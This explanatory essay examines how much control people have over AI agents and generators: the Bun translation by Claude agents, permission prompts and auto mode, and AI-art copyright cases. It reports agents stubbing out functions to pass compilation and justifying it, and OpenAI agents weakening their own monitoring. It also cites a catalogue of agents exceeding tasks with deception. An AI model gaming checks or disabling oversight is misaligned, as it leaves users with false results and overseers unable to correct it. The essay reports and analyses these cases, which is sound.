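Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested whether people feel that they caused something when a computer did it on their instructions. In the first of two online experiments, participants chose a direction with an arrow key in half the trials, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Each key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said the direction, such as "left", and a square on the screen moved that way.

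After each trial, participants estimated one of three intervals: from the key press to the beep, from the beep to the voice, or from the voice to the movement. A shorter estimate counts as intentional binding, an indirect sign that people feel in control. The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the first interval and overestimated the last, with no reliable error for the middle one. Choosing the direction made no difference to their estimates.

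The second experiment removed the beep and gave people a stake in the outcome. A key press made the voice say "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way, winning or losing ten points. After a correction for the length of the interval, the 47 people in the analysis judged the time from key press to voice about 42 ms too short. They judged the time from voice to movement about 31 ms too long, though this was not statistically significant. Whether people had chosen the direction again made no difference to these estimates. But when Didion and colleagues asked them how much they had caused the character's movement, they mostly gave high ratings if they had chosen the direction and low ones if they had pressed the space bar.

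The ratings followed people's causal control over the character's direction fairly well. An arrow key gave people one bit of influence over where the character went, while the space bar only controlled when it moved.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response to their instruction but not over the final outcome, even when they judge that they caused it. Only the second experiment clearly supports the claim about the computer's response. The claim about the outcome also has a problem, because the last interval began with the computer's voice and included no action by the participant. Asking participants to estimate the whole time from key press to movement would test it more directly. The correction for length also forces the average error across all trials to about zero, so if people judge one interval too short, they will appear to judge another too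 long. Didion and colleagues found a similar pattern in the uncorrected errors, but a group that only watched would have been a better baseline.

*Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments with pairs of people. In the first, a leader pressed a key to cause a tone, which was the signal for a follower to press another key. Leaders judged the time between the tone and the follower's key press to be shorter than followers did, which suggests that leaders felt some agency over what the follower did. In the second, the follower's key press also caused a tone, and leaders and followers did not differ in how they judged the time between that key press and its tone. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the second tone may have come too long after the leader's action, or that too much had happened in between. Both explanations would apply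 even more strongly to a coding agent, which may finish hours and hundreds of steps after the instruction.

Pfister's leaders had little to decide, since they had one key and nothing depended on the tone. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested orders with painful consequences. Thirty-six women took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The commander could order the agent to give the victim an electric shock, for which commander and agent each earned five cents. Commanders estimated the time between the agent's key press and a tone at 477 ms on average, almost the same as when they watched the agent choose (475 ms). When the women chose and pressed the key themselves, their estimates averaged 437 ms.

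Yet these commanders still accepted responsibility, rating theirs at 81.5% on average. This was not reliably lower than the 89% they reported for shocks they had chosen and delivered themselves. Accepting responsibility did not make them more restrained when giving orders. They ordered about 32 shocks in 60 trials, slightly more than the roughly 29 they delivered by choice.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

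People give coding agents much longer orders than "left" or "shock", but the result can be far longer still. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

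Suppose he could type at 10 bits per second, a rate that recurs in the debate over faster brain interfaces, and that he never stopped to eat or sleep. The most he could have typed is:

11 days × 86,400 seconds × 10 bits = 9.5 million bits

For the code, assume 30 characters per line and one bit per character, which is roughly what Shannon estimated for English text when the reader knows what came before:

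535,496 lines × 30 characters × 1 bit = 16 million bits

If he had typed without a break, he could have specified at most 59% of the code, or 30% if he had typed for twelve hours a day. He actually spent most of the time watching the agents and reading their output. Before the work began, he discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, in which he could have supplied at most 108,000 bits, or less than 1% of the total.

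These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If code is more predictable than English and each character carries only half a bit of information, continuous typing would have supplied all the information in the code.

More seriously, the comparison also treats the program as if nobody had specified any of it before May 2026. A woman who photocopies a 300-page book presses one button, but she decides every word of the copy by choosing the book. Sumner had begun writing Bun in 2021, and he wanted Rust code that looked like a direct translation of the Zig. His test suite, which made more than a million checks, was written in a third language, so it could test the new version exactly as it had tested the old one.

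The important figure is how much information was still missing once Claude had the old code and the tests. At one bit per line, it would be about 535,000 bits, which a person could type in 15 hours. Nobody has measured the real figure. Many of the remaining choices, such as the name of a temporary variable, would not have mattered to Sumner.

A short instruction can also change much of the result. Sumner wanted all the code to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program it can run. Some agents achieved this by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then gave the agents that reviewed the code a rule that if a workaround needs a paragraph of explanation, the code is wrong. The problem stopped within a few hours. The rule is about 100 characters long, or about 100 bits on the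 same assumption, and it applied to the whole program.

Sumner's control was weakest where the tests did not check the result and he did not look at it himself. The Zig code reserved space for file names in blocks of 2,048. In the translation, Claude used 64 as a temporary value and never replaced it, which cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects hit the limit. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed.

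A new program would leave many more decisions to the model. If a hairdresser asks for "a booking app for my salon", there is no existing code or test to guide it. The model has to decide whether clients can cancel on the day of their appointment, and she may not learn what it decided until a client tries to.

### Plans, prompts, interruptions and reviews

The first instruction is rarely the user's only input. Most coding tools let her step in before, during and after the work, and she can decide different things at each stage.

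A plan lets the person correct the agent before it changes anything. Suppose the shop owner's agent proposes to compress the product photos and remove a fraud check that slows the page down. She can accept the first idea and forbid the second, and because she replies in words, she can also suggest something the plan left out. A plan covers only what the agent can foresee, so it helps to try it on a small part of the job first. Sumner tested his plan on three files before he ran the agents on all 1,448.

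A permission prompt shows the user a single command, which she can allow or refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts don't show what the command will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that prompts with too little information played a part in 31 of them and automatic approval played a part in 80.

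Some tools ask for permission once for a whole session. Others run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can act without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84%. The user then controls the agent mainly through the sandbox's limits. If she has put her only copy of the customer records inside the sandbox, the agent can delete them without asking her.

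She can interrupt the agent and give it a new instruction if she is watching and understands what she sees. Sumner's agents shared the same folders, and about two minutes into the full run they began to undo each other's work. He noticed and had Claude add a rule against the commands that caused this, but if he had gone to bed, the agents might have wasted a night.

In the last step, review, she can read the finished code, test it, change it or throw it away. Few people can read everything a large team of agents produces. The translation of Bun added about a million lines, and even if Sumner had read for twelve hours a day throughout the work, he would have had less than half a second for each. He read a lot of the new code beside the old, and for the rest he checked that the reviewing agents were finding real mistakes.

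Review also comes too late for some actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates the code that an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of an action may not appear in the code. If the agent tests the page by uploading the shop's customer list to an outside website, the finished page won't show that it did.

### How people use the approve button

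Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the user had to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it for 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

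Anthropic explains both trends by saying that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. Other explanations also fit. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Also, everyone in these figures had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start.

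In the same data, people gave the agent a good deal of information after the first instruction. They interrupted most often to correct the agent or supply technical details it lacked (32% of interruptions). Claude Code also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but people did not get less of what they wanted, since the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

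Prompts to approve single actions seem to give people much less control than plans do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. By the entropy formula, an answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits on average. An answer to a plan carries up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much, not counting anything the user writes to explain a rejection.

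Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what the experiment was about. One prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

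Anthropic tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a second piece of software checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. A person who checked every command after the software would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode works better than having people click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it protects against hidden instructions in the files and web pages an agent reads.

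A second comparison by Anthropic is weaker because people do not choose between manual approval and auto mode at random. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck interviews Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who returns to approving commands by hand when he works on live systems, where a mistake could be catastrophic. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the work is riskier.

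The other engineers in Vorwerck's article make similar exceptions. Kai Zhou, who works on self-driving software at Nuro, lets auto mode handle all his own coding but checks each comment that Claude writes on a colleague's work before it is sent. Evan Magnussen, of Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The article promotes the product, so its engineers are satisfied customers. Still, they review actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, which seems a better use of their attention than approving every command.

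Didion and colleagues recommend adding "friction", small obstacles that make people stop and think about their responsibility for what a computer does on their behalf. A permission prompt is one such obstacle, but the testers' results suggest that it stops working when people see it dozens of times a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. A tool that uses clicks to learn which actions its user is happy with could therefore misjudge them.

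Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default. The user no longer approves most actions, so she controls the work mainly through the instruction, the plan, the limits she has set and her chance to interrupt.

### Who authorised the action

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them (Reuters, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The company thinks this may have been what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. Other developers have also seen agents exceed their instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI-testing research group METR,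 includes 25 cases in which an agent both went beyond its task and showed some deception. The catalogue does not establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

The people who instructed OpenAI's agents had not asked for this, so it is unclear who, if anyone, authorised it. Under American law, a human agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what his employer or client has said and done, that they want it done. A house-sitter told to "keep the place tidy" may throw out last week's newspapers but not the owner's letters. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law does not count a computer program as an agent in this sense, but the test is still useful for separating what an instruction could be made to mean from what the person who gave it allowed.

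By this test, "make the checkout page load faster" covers compressing the photos, even if the shop owner never thought of photos. It does not cover removing the fraud check, though that would also speed up the page, because she would have refused if the agent had described the change, and a competent human programmer would have known that.

She could have written "and leave the fraud check alone", but she would also have had to mention the tax calculation, the backups and everything else she wanted to keep. A short instruction works only because the software fills in what people usually want. This guessing can give her a faster page from six words, but it can also give her a change she would never have allowed.

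Rules written in advance can exclude some of the bad guesses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background write such rules in plain language, based on an action's consequences. The paper notes earlier findings that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, "Never delete anything" would protect the shop's records, but it would also stop the agent from deleting its own temporary files.

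Whether the owner authorised the removal of the fraud check also depends on what she saw. If a prompt read "Remove the fraud check?" and she clicked "yes", she authorised it, however little attention she was paying. If the prompt showed only "python3 update.py", she allowed a command without knowing what it would do. If approval was automatic, she made no decision about the fraud check. She had decided earlier to let the software choose, and she might be at fault for that if the risk was obvious, for instance if she let the agent work on the live shop on its busiest day of the year.

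Kunsman takes a stricter view of his own work, telling Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That fairly describes an engineer's duty to his employer, but it does not settle how much responsibility the toolmaker should bear. A company whose own experiment found that people approved 86% of dangerous commands cannot reasonably treat a click as proof that the user understood and agreed. When the company replaces the click with its own software, it takes over a decision the user used to make, so it should answer for more of the harm the software lets through.

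The company can reply that the user knows things it cannot, such as that the folder called "old" holds the only copy of her accounts. She can also switch auto mode off. These are good reasons to hold her responsible for what she gives the agent access to, but weaker reasons to blame her when the agent does something that no reasonable reading of her instruction would cover.

OpenAI built the agents, set the tasks and owned the monitoring systems, so it is responsible for the result whichever employee typed the instruction. Responsibility is harder to assign in the shop, where the owner, the agent's developer and the bank that refunds the defrauded customers may all be different parties, each with a reason to blame another.

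To settle such a dispute, an investigator would need the original instruction, the plan, each prompt as the owner saw it and the commands that ran. The agent's own summary would not be enough, because in five of the cases METR lists, the agent took steps that might have misled even a user who looked closely. The investigator could also give the same instruction to the same software a hundred times on a copy of the shop. If the agent removed the fraud check in only two runs, it would be hard to argue that the owner's wording called for it.

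## Text prompts, image editing and copyright

The shop owner and the agent's developer would each prefer the other to take responsibility for the missing fraud check. But when software produces a picture that people admire, the user is usually glad to take credit for it and may want the copyright, the legal right to stop others from copying a work. The author is normally the first owner of the copyright, so a court has to decide how much of the picture the user controlled.

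Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so anyone may paint a cat in a dressing gown but may not copy someone else's painting of one without permission. American law also requires a human author, whom the Supreme Court has described as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The work needs only a little creativity, and effort does not count towards this requirement. Someone who types "a cat in a dressing gown" into an image generator has supplied the idea, but it is less clear whether they have also supplied the expression.

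### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a hired artist. In one case it cites, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In another, a man gave a printer maps and detailed directions for combining them. The court treated him as the author because the printer had only followed his directions mechanically. A speech implant that accurately types what its user is trying to say resembles the printer, even if a language model helps to identify the words.

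The Office considers image generators more like the programmers. The Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with "highly detailed wood". The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. The software determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

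Douer and Meyer's entropy measure implies that the software determined whatever the prompt left unpredictable. But a predictable picture would not prove that the user controlled it, and the Office likewise says that the degree of control matters more than predictability. Some generators let users fix the "seed", a number that starts the random process, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. Similarly, a vending machine delivers the same chocolate bar whenever a customer presses B4, though the customer did not make it.

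Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the US Copyright Office that a prompt can be detailed enough to make its writer the author of the output. The Office accepts that this may become true if future systems follow prompts more closely.

### Drawings, arrangements and local edits

Users have more control when they can show the software what they want. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it and used software to turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the placement of the leaves were still visible, and the US Copyright Office registered those parts but not the realistic lighting and shadows. The Office refused to register a picture that another applicant made by having software repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because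 the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

Copyright can also protect the way a person arranges AI-generated images. Kashtanova used the image generator Midjourney to illustrate a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The US Copyright Office decided that copyright covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

Local editing lets a user change one part of a picture and keep the rest. In an example from Midjourney, the user marks the path in a picture of a meadow and asks to replace it with a stream. The Office says that such edits can make the result copyrightable in some cases, but that selecting and arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough.

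### 624 prompts

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He applied for copyright in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the picture had been in the news, so the Copyright Office asked him how he had made it.

Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four images. He chose one, asked for four variations on it and picked one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He wanted copyright in the whole picture, so the Office refused to register it, and refused again after each of his two requests to reconsider.

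Allen sued in September 2024. Both sides have asked the judge to decide *Allen v. Perlmutter* without a trial. The case was still pending when Myers (2026) described it in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* on 25 November 2026.

The ruling may not settle how much prompting is enough for copyright. The judge has to decide whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell it to reconsider his application. The Supreme Court also left the question open in March 2026, when it declined to hear an appeal by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. Thaler had named his software as the author and claimed no creative part in the picture, according to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*.

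### Steering or selecting

The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that entering hundreds of prompts gives a user no more control over the picture than entering one, and calls the process "re-rolling" the dice. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one.

If Allen only selected pictures, he supplied little information. His 624 sets of four make 2,496 pictures, and choosing one supplies log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3, bits. Choosing among the four variations adds 2 bits, for a total of about 13. Entering twice as many prompts would have added only one more bit.

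But Allen could learn from the result of each prompt. He may have discovered which words produced the light or the costumes he wanted. His last prompt would then have given him more control than his first, even if Midjourney processed each one separately.

Repeated runs could test this, as with the coding agent. If a feature Allen wanted appeared much more often with his last prompt than with his first, his revisions had given him some control over it. But Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, so the Office had only his general description. The Office could also reply that any stable features, such as the style and the type of scene, were only ideas. That reply would be less convincing if his prompt reliably determined where each figure stood and what she wore.

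Allen also argues that artists can adopt lucky accidents as their own. In a 1951 case about engravings, a court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could keep the change and claim copyright in it. The Office replies that the copyist still made the mark. The law professor Daniel Gervais notes that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery does not become its author.

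### Thirty-five small choices

*A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows a face like a stained-glass window, with three eyes and a slice of cheese melting over its head. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the software company Invoke, made it from an AI-generated image by inpainting. He marked a region, had the software generate several versions of it and chose one. He generated about 35 elements this way.

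The Office rejected the application in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025, a day after it announced its findings on prompts. The Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material", according to its letter, quoted in PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025).

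Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) points out that the edits took ten minutes and that the first and last versions look very similar. The editing time should not matter, since the Office also gave Allen no credit for the time he spent on his 624 prompts. The similarity matters more, because the copyright covers only what Keirsey contributed.

Keirsey's method allows more control than choosing among whole pictures. If the software offered four versions of each region, his 35 choices would carry 70 bits, about five times as much as Allen's selections. He would have needed only 140 fragments to choose from, while Allen had 2,496 pictures. Keirsey could keep what he liked and change the rest, whereas Allen had to accept or reject each picture as a whole until he reached Photoshop. The comparison leaves out the wording of the prompts and Keirsey's choice of where to edit, and copyright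 decisions are not based on bit counts. But it does show why many small choices can give more control than one choice from a very large set.

Invoke says that when it registered the picture, it claimed rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the parts, but not in the AI-generated parts themselves. Copying the whole picture would therefore infringe the copyright, but copying only the slice of cheese probably would not.

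The legal scholar Edward Lee welcomes the registration but rejects the Office's distinction between prompts and inpainting. He points out in *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) that inpainting uses prompts too. He thinks the test should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means.

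Copyright should depend on whether the user can change one thing in a picture and leave the rest alone. Lee is right that the kind of tool should not decide it. Newer image generators increasingly let users make such changes with words. In its brief, the government acknowledges that models released in early 2025 can edit a picture in response to plain English, but says that Allen's case does not concern them. A user who types "move the lamp to the left" and keeps everything else is doing much the same as Keirsey, so the argument about re-rolling the dice does not apply to this kind of prompting.

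### The camera comparison

Brooks (2026) explains in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera. Allen's main precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company that had copied the photograph argued that a machine had made it. The Court replied that the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

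The Office answers that the photographer decided how these things would look, while Allen described what he wanted and Midjourney determined how it would look. It adds that photographers do not hold copyright in everything their pictures show. In *Harney v. Sony*, a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a girl riding on her father's back did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

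A tourist's snapshot is a harder comparison for the Copyright Office. The tourist may choose only where to stand and when to press the button, yet she can usually claim copyright in the photo. Someone who writes a 200-word prompt may make many more decisions, but the tourist's few choices affect the picture directly. If she steps to the left, she sees the view change before she takes the picture, whereas a prompt writer who adds "seen from the left" may get a view from the right.

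This supports the Office's refusal to grant Allen copyright in the whole image, since Midjourney followed prompts only loosely in 2022. But the tourist has copyright in her framing even though she has none in the cathedral she photographed. By the same reasoning, a prompt writer could have rights in the details that the prompt reliably determined, but not in the rest.

### Other countries

The Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompts in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had used more than 150 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion, then adjusted the result. The court held that his prompts and adjustments reflected his intellectual effort and personal expression, so he was the author. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. In a later case, a court in Zhangjiagang denied protection to AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair after the designer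 failed to produce a record of the creative choices behind them.

The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office differ partly over what repeated prompting shows. The court treated repeated choices and adjustments as evidence of authorship, while the Office treats the need for hundreds of attempts as evidence that the user lacked control. Japan's 2024 guidelines list the number of attempts as one factor, along with the detail of the prompts, the user's selection among outputs and any later changes. South Korea is closer to the American position and protects only what a person adds or creatively arranges.

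A court in Munich denied copyright protection to AI-generated images that it found too generic, The Decoder reports, but it left open the possibility of protecting work with substantial human input. British law has an unusual rule from 1988 for computer-generated works with no human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author and protects the work for 50 years. It is unclear whether this rule applies to modern image generators. If it does, someone could be the legal author of a picture without controlling its details.

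### Whether people feel the work is theirs

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested how prompt length affects this feeling. Each of the 31 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths. They then rated how much each story felt like theirs, including how responsible for it and connected to it they felt.

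| What the person wrote | Average words | Similarity to final story (0 to 1) | Felt ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 3 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 67 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 160 | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The story itself, without AI | 171 | 1 | 6.29 |

People felt more ownership of a story when they wrote more, but those who wrote a prompt almost as long as the story still felt much less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves. Effort doesn't seem to explain this gap, because they found the two tasks about equally demanding. One difference was that GPT-3.5 could change the words in the prompt. People also felt more ownership when the final text was closer to what they had written.

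In a second experiment with even longer prompts, people's sense of ownership levelled off. Joshi and Vogel then made people hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds, with a shorter wait for longer prompts. People wrote longer prompts than they did without a delay.

A person's legal claim to authorship may also be stronger when the output is more similar to their prompt. In the longer-prompt conditions, 40% of prompts contained only plot details and read like unfinished stories. The Copyright Office says people keep copyright in their own creative writing where it remains visible in the output. A participant whose sentences remained in GPT-3.5's story could have a claim to those sentences, but someone who supplied only three nouns could not.

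Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested whether a better interface could preserve the feeling of ownership. Their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with general AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The software offered one sentence at a time, only when asked, and the writer could accept or ignore it. Compared with the email, felt ownership was still about 1 point lower on a 7-point scale for the proposal and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of this may be due to the task, since people may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email.

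Half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. The imitation raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points relative to the other participants, but it also raised the AI-generated share of their text by about five percentage points. Under the American rules, they would therefore be able to claim copyright in less of the text.

Google DeepMind researchers Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tried giving people more control before the software produced anything. Their system, described in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, shows users what it has assumed about their prompt. If someone asks for a cat's party, the system may add a table or a disco ball to its plan, and the user can remove it. The system also asks questions with three to five possible answers, and the user can choose one or let the system decide.

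Eight people from the researchers' own institution used it to make text, images and video. They rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), where 3 meant no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). One participant felt no ownership of the final product because the system had offered options at every step. Another felt "still the author regardless". With eight people and no comparison group, these figures mainly suggest that people can feel in control of the process without feeling like the author.

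People may also sign work that does not feel like theirs. Joshi and Vogel's *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose or edited AI-written postcards. They felt little ownership of the text but did not name the AI as an author, which the paper refers to as the "AI Ghostwriter Effect". A signature on an AI-assisted work is therefore weak evidence that the person felt like its author, and weaker evidence that they controlled what it says.

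Feelings and the law also differ on effort. Joshi and Vogel's participants felt more ownership of stories that took more effort, and it would be natural for Allen to feel the same about a picture that took 624 prompts. American copyright law gives him no credit for that work. It also treats an employer as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs, so Invoke is the legal author of *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, even though Keirsey made the choices in it.

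## The proposal to keep control of AI through faster brain interfaces

Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to get the picture he wanted, partly because a few words describe a picture only loosely. Elon Musk thinks slow human communication will cause much bigger problems as AI becomes more capable. He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that people could exchange information with computers fast enough to keep AI in line with what they want.

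### Musk's argument

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* records an August 2024 interview in which Musk gave most of the argument. It has four steps:

1. People's output is slow. Averaged over a whole day, Musk says, a person communicates less than one bit per second.
2. This will leave people unable to direct advanced AI. An AI that communicates at terabits per second will get bored waiting for a few words, and will find dealing with a person "like talking to a tree".
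3. Implants can raise the rate. Musk predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years.
4. A higher rate will keep human will in charge. Musk suggests that AI may need people as a "source of will", and that much faster output would help align AI with what people collectively want.

Elon Musk has made similar claims for years. Song's *Neuralink* quotes him as saying that AI will diverge from people "just because it can't talk to us". In CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020), he hopes for a world controlled by humanity's combined will. He suggests that faster interfaces may help with AI safety, but does not present them as a complete solution.

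Musk's daily average is about right. Someone who says 16,000 words a day, at five letters per word and one bit per letter, produces 80,000 bits in 86,400 seconds, or 0.93 bits per second. But the average includes sleep and silence, and a person who says nothing for an hour may have nothing to say. Musk's argument depends on how fast people communicate when they are trying to.

The claim about boredom is weaker. Software can wait for an answer as long as its designers want it to, and a coding agent that needs permission to run a command will wait all night. However, people might lose control even if AI never gets bored. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for approval may outcompete one that doesn't, so managers may require approval for fewer and fewer decisions. A fast machine can also do more damage between human corrections. An implant would help with these problems only if people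 are slow because speaking and typing are slow.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the limit lies mainly in thought. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, counting only differences that change the result of a task. Their main example is an expert typist copying a text at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

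2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that 10 bits per second amounts to about 1,000 possible letter strings in the next second, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pressing a key harder doesn't increase that number because the text stays the same.

Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random, which they wouldn't do if their fingers set the limit. A random letter carries 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so someone limited to 10 bits per second could type only about two of them per second, compared with ten letters of English.

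Zheng and Meister also consider a task in which people take in information before they use their hands to show what they know. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of study. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so he took in:

65 bits / 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second

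He then solved the cube in about 7.3 seconds, a rate of 8.9 bits per second. If his hands had been the main obstacle, he should have studied the cube much faster than he solved it.

Having to remember the whole cube may have slowed Cherry down. Zheng and Meister compare his task with a contest in which people memorise a shuffled pack of cards and recall the order after five minutes. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits per second, even though the competitor had to remember the cards for much longer than Cherry had to remember the cube.

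Laboratory experiments also suggest that choosing takes time. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment by Hick in which people's reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options they had, as it would if they processed information at a constant rate. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how long people saw a stimulus and how uncertain they were about what it would be. They estimated that cognitive control, which selects what reaches conscious attention, handles only 3 to 4 bits per second.

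The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. For speech, it gives 39 bits per second, from a comparison of 17 languages, while their own method gives 13 for English at 160 words a minute. Such estimates depend on how well the listener can predict what comes next. Musk's megabit per second is 20,000 times the highest figure in the table, so these differences matter little to his forecast.

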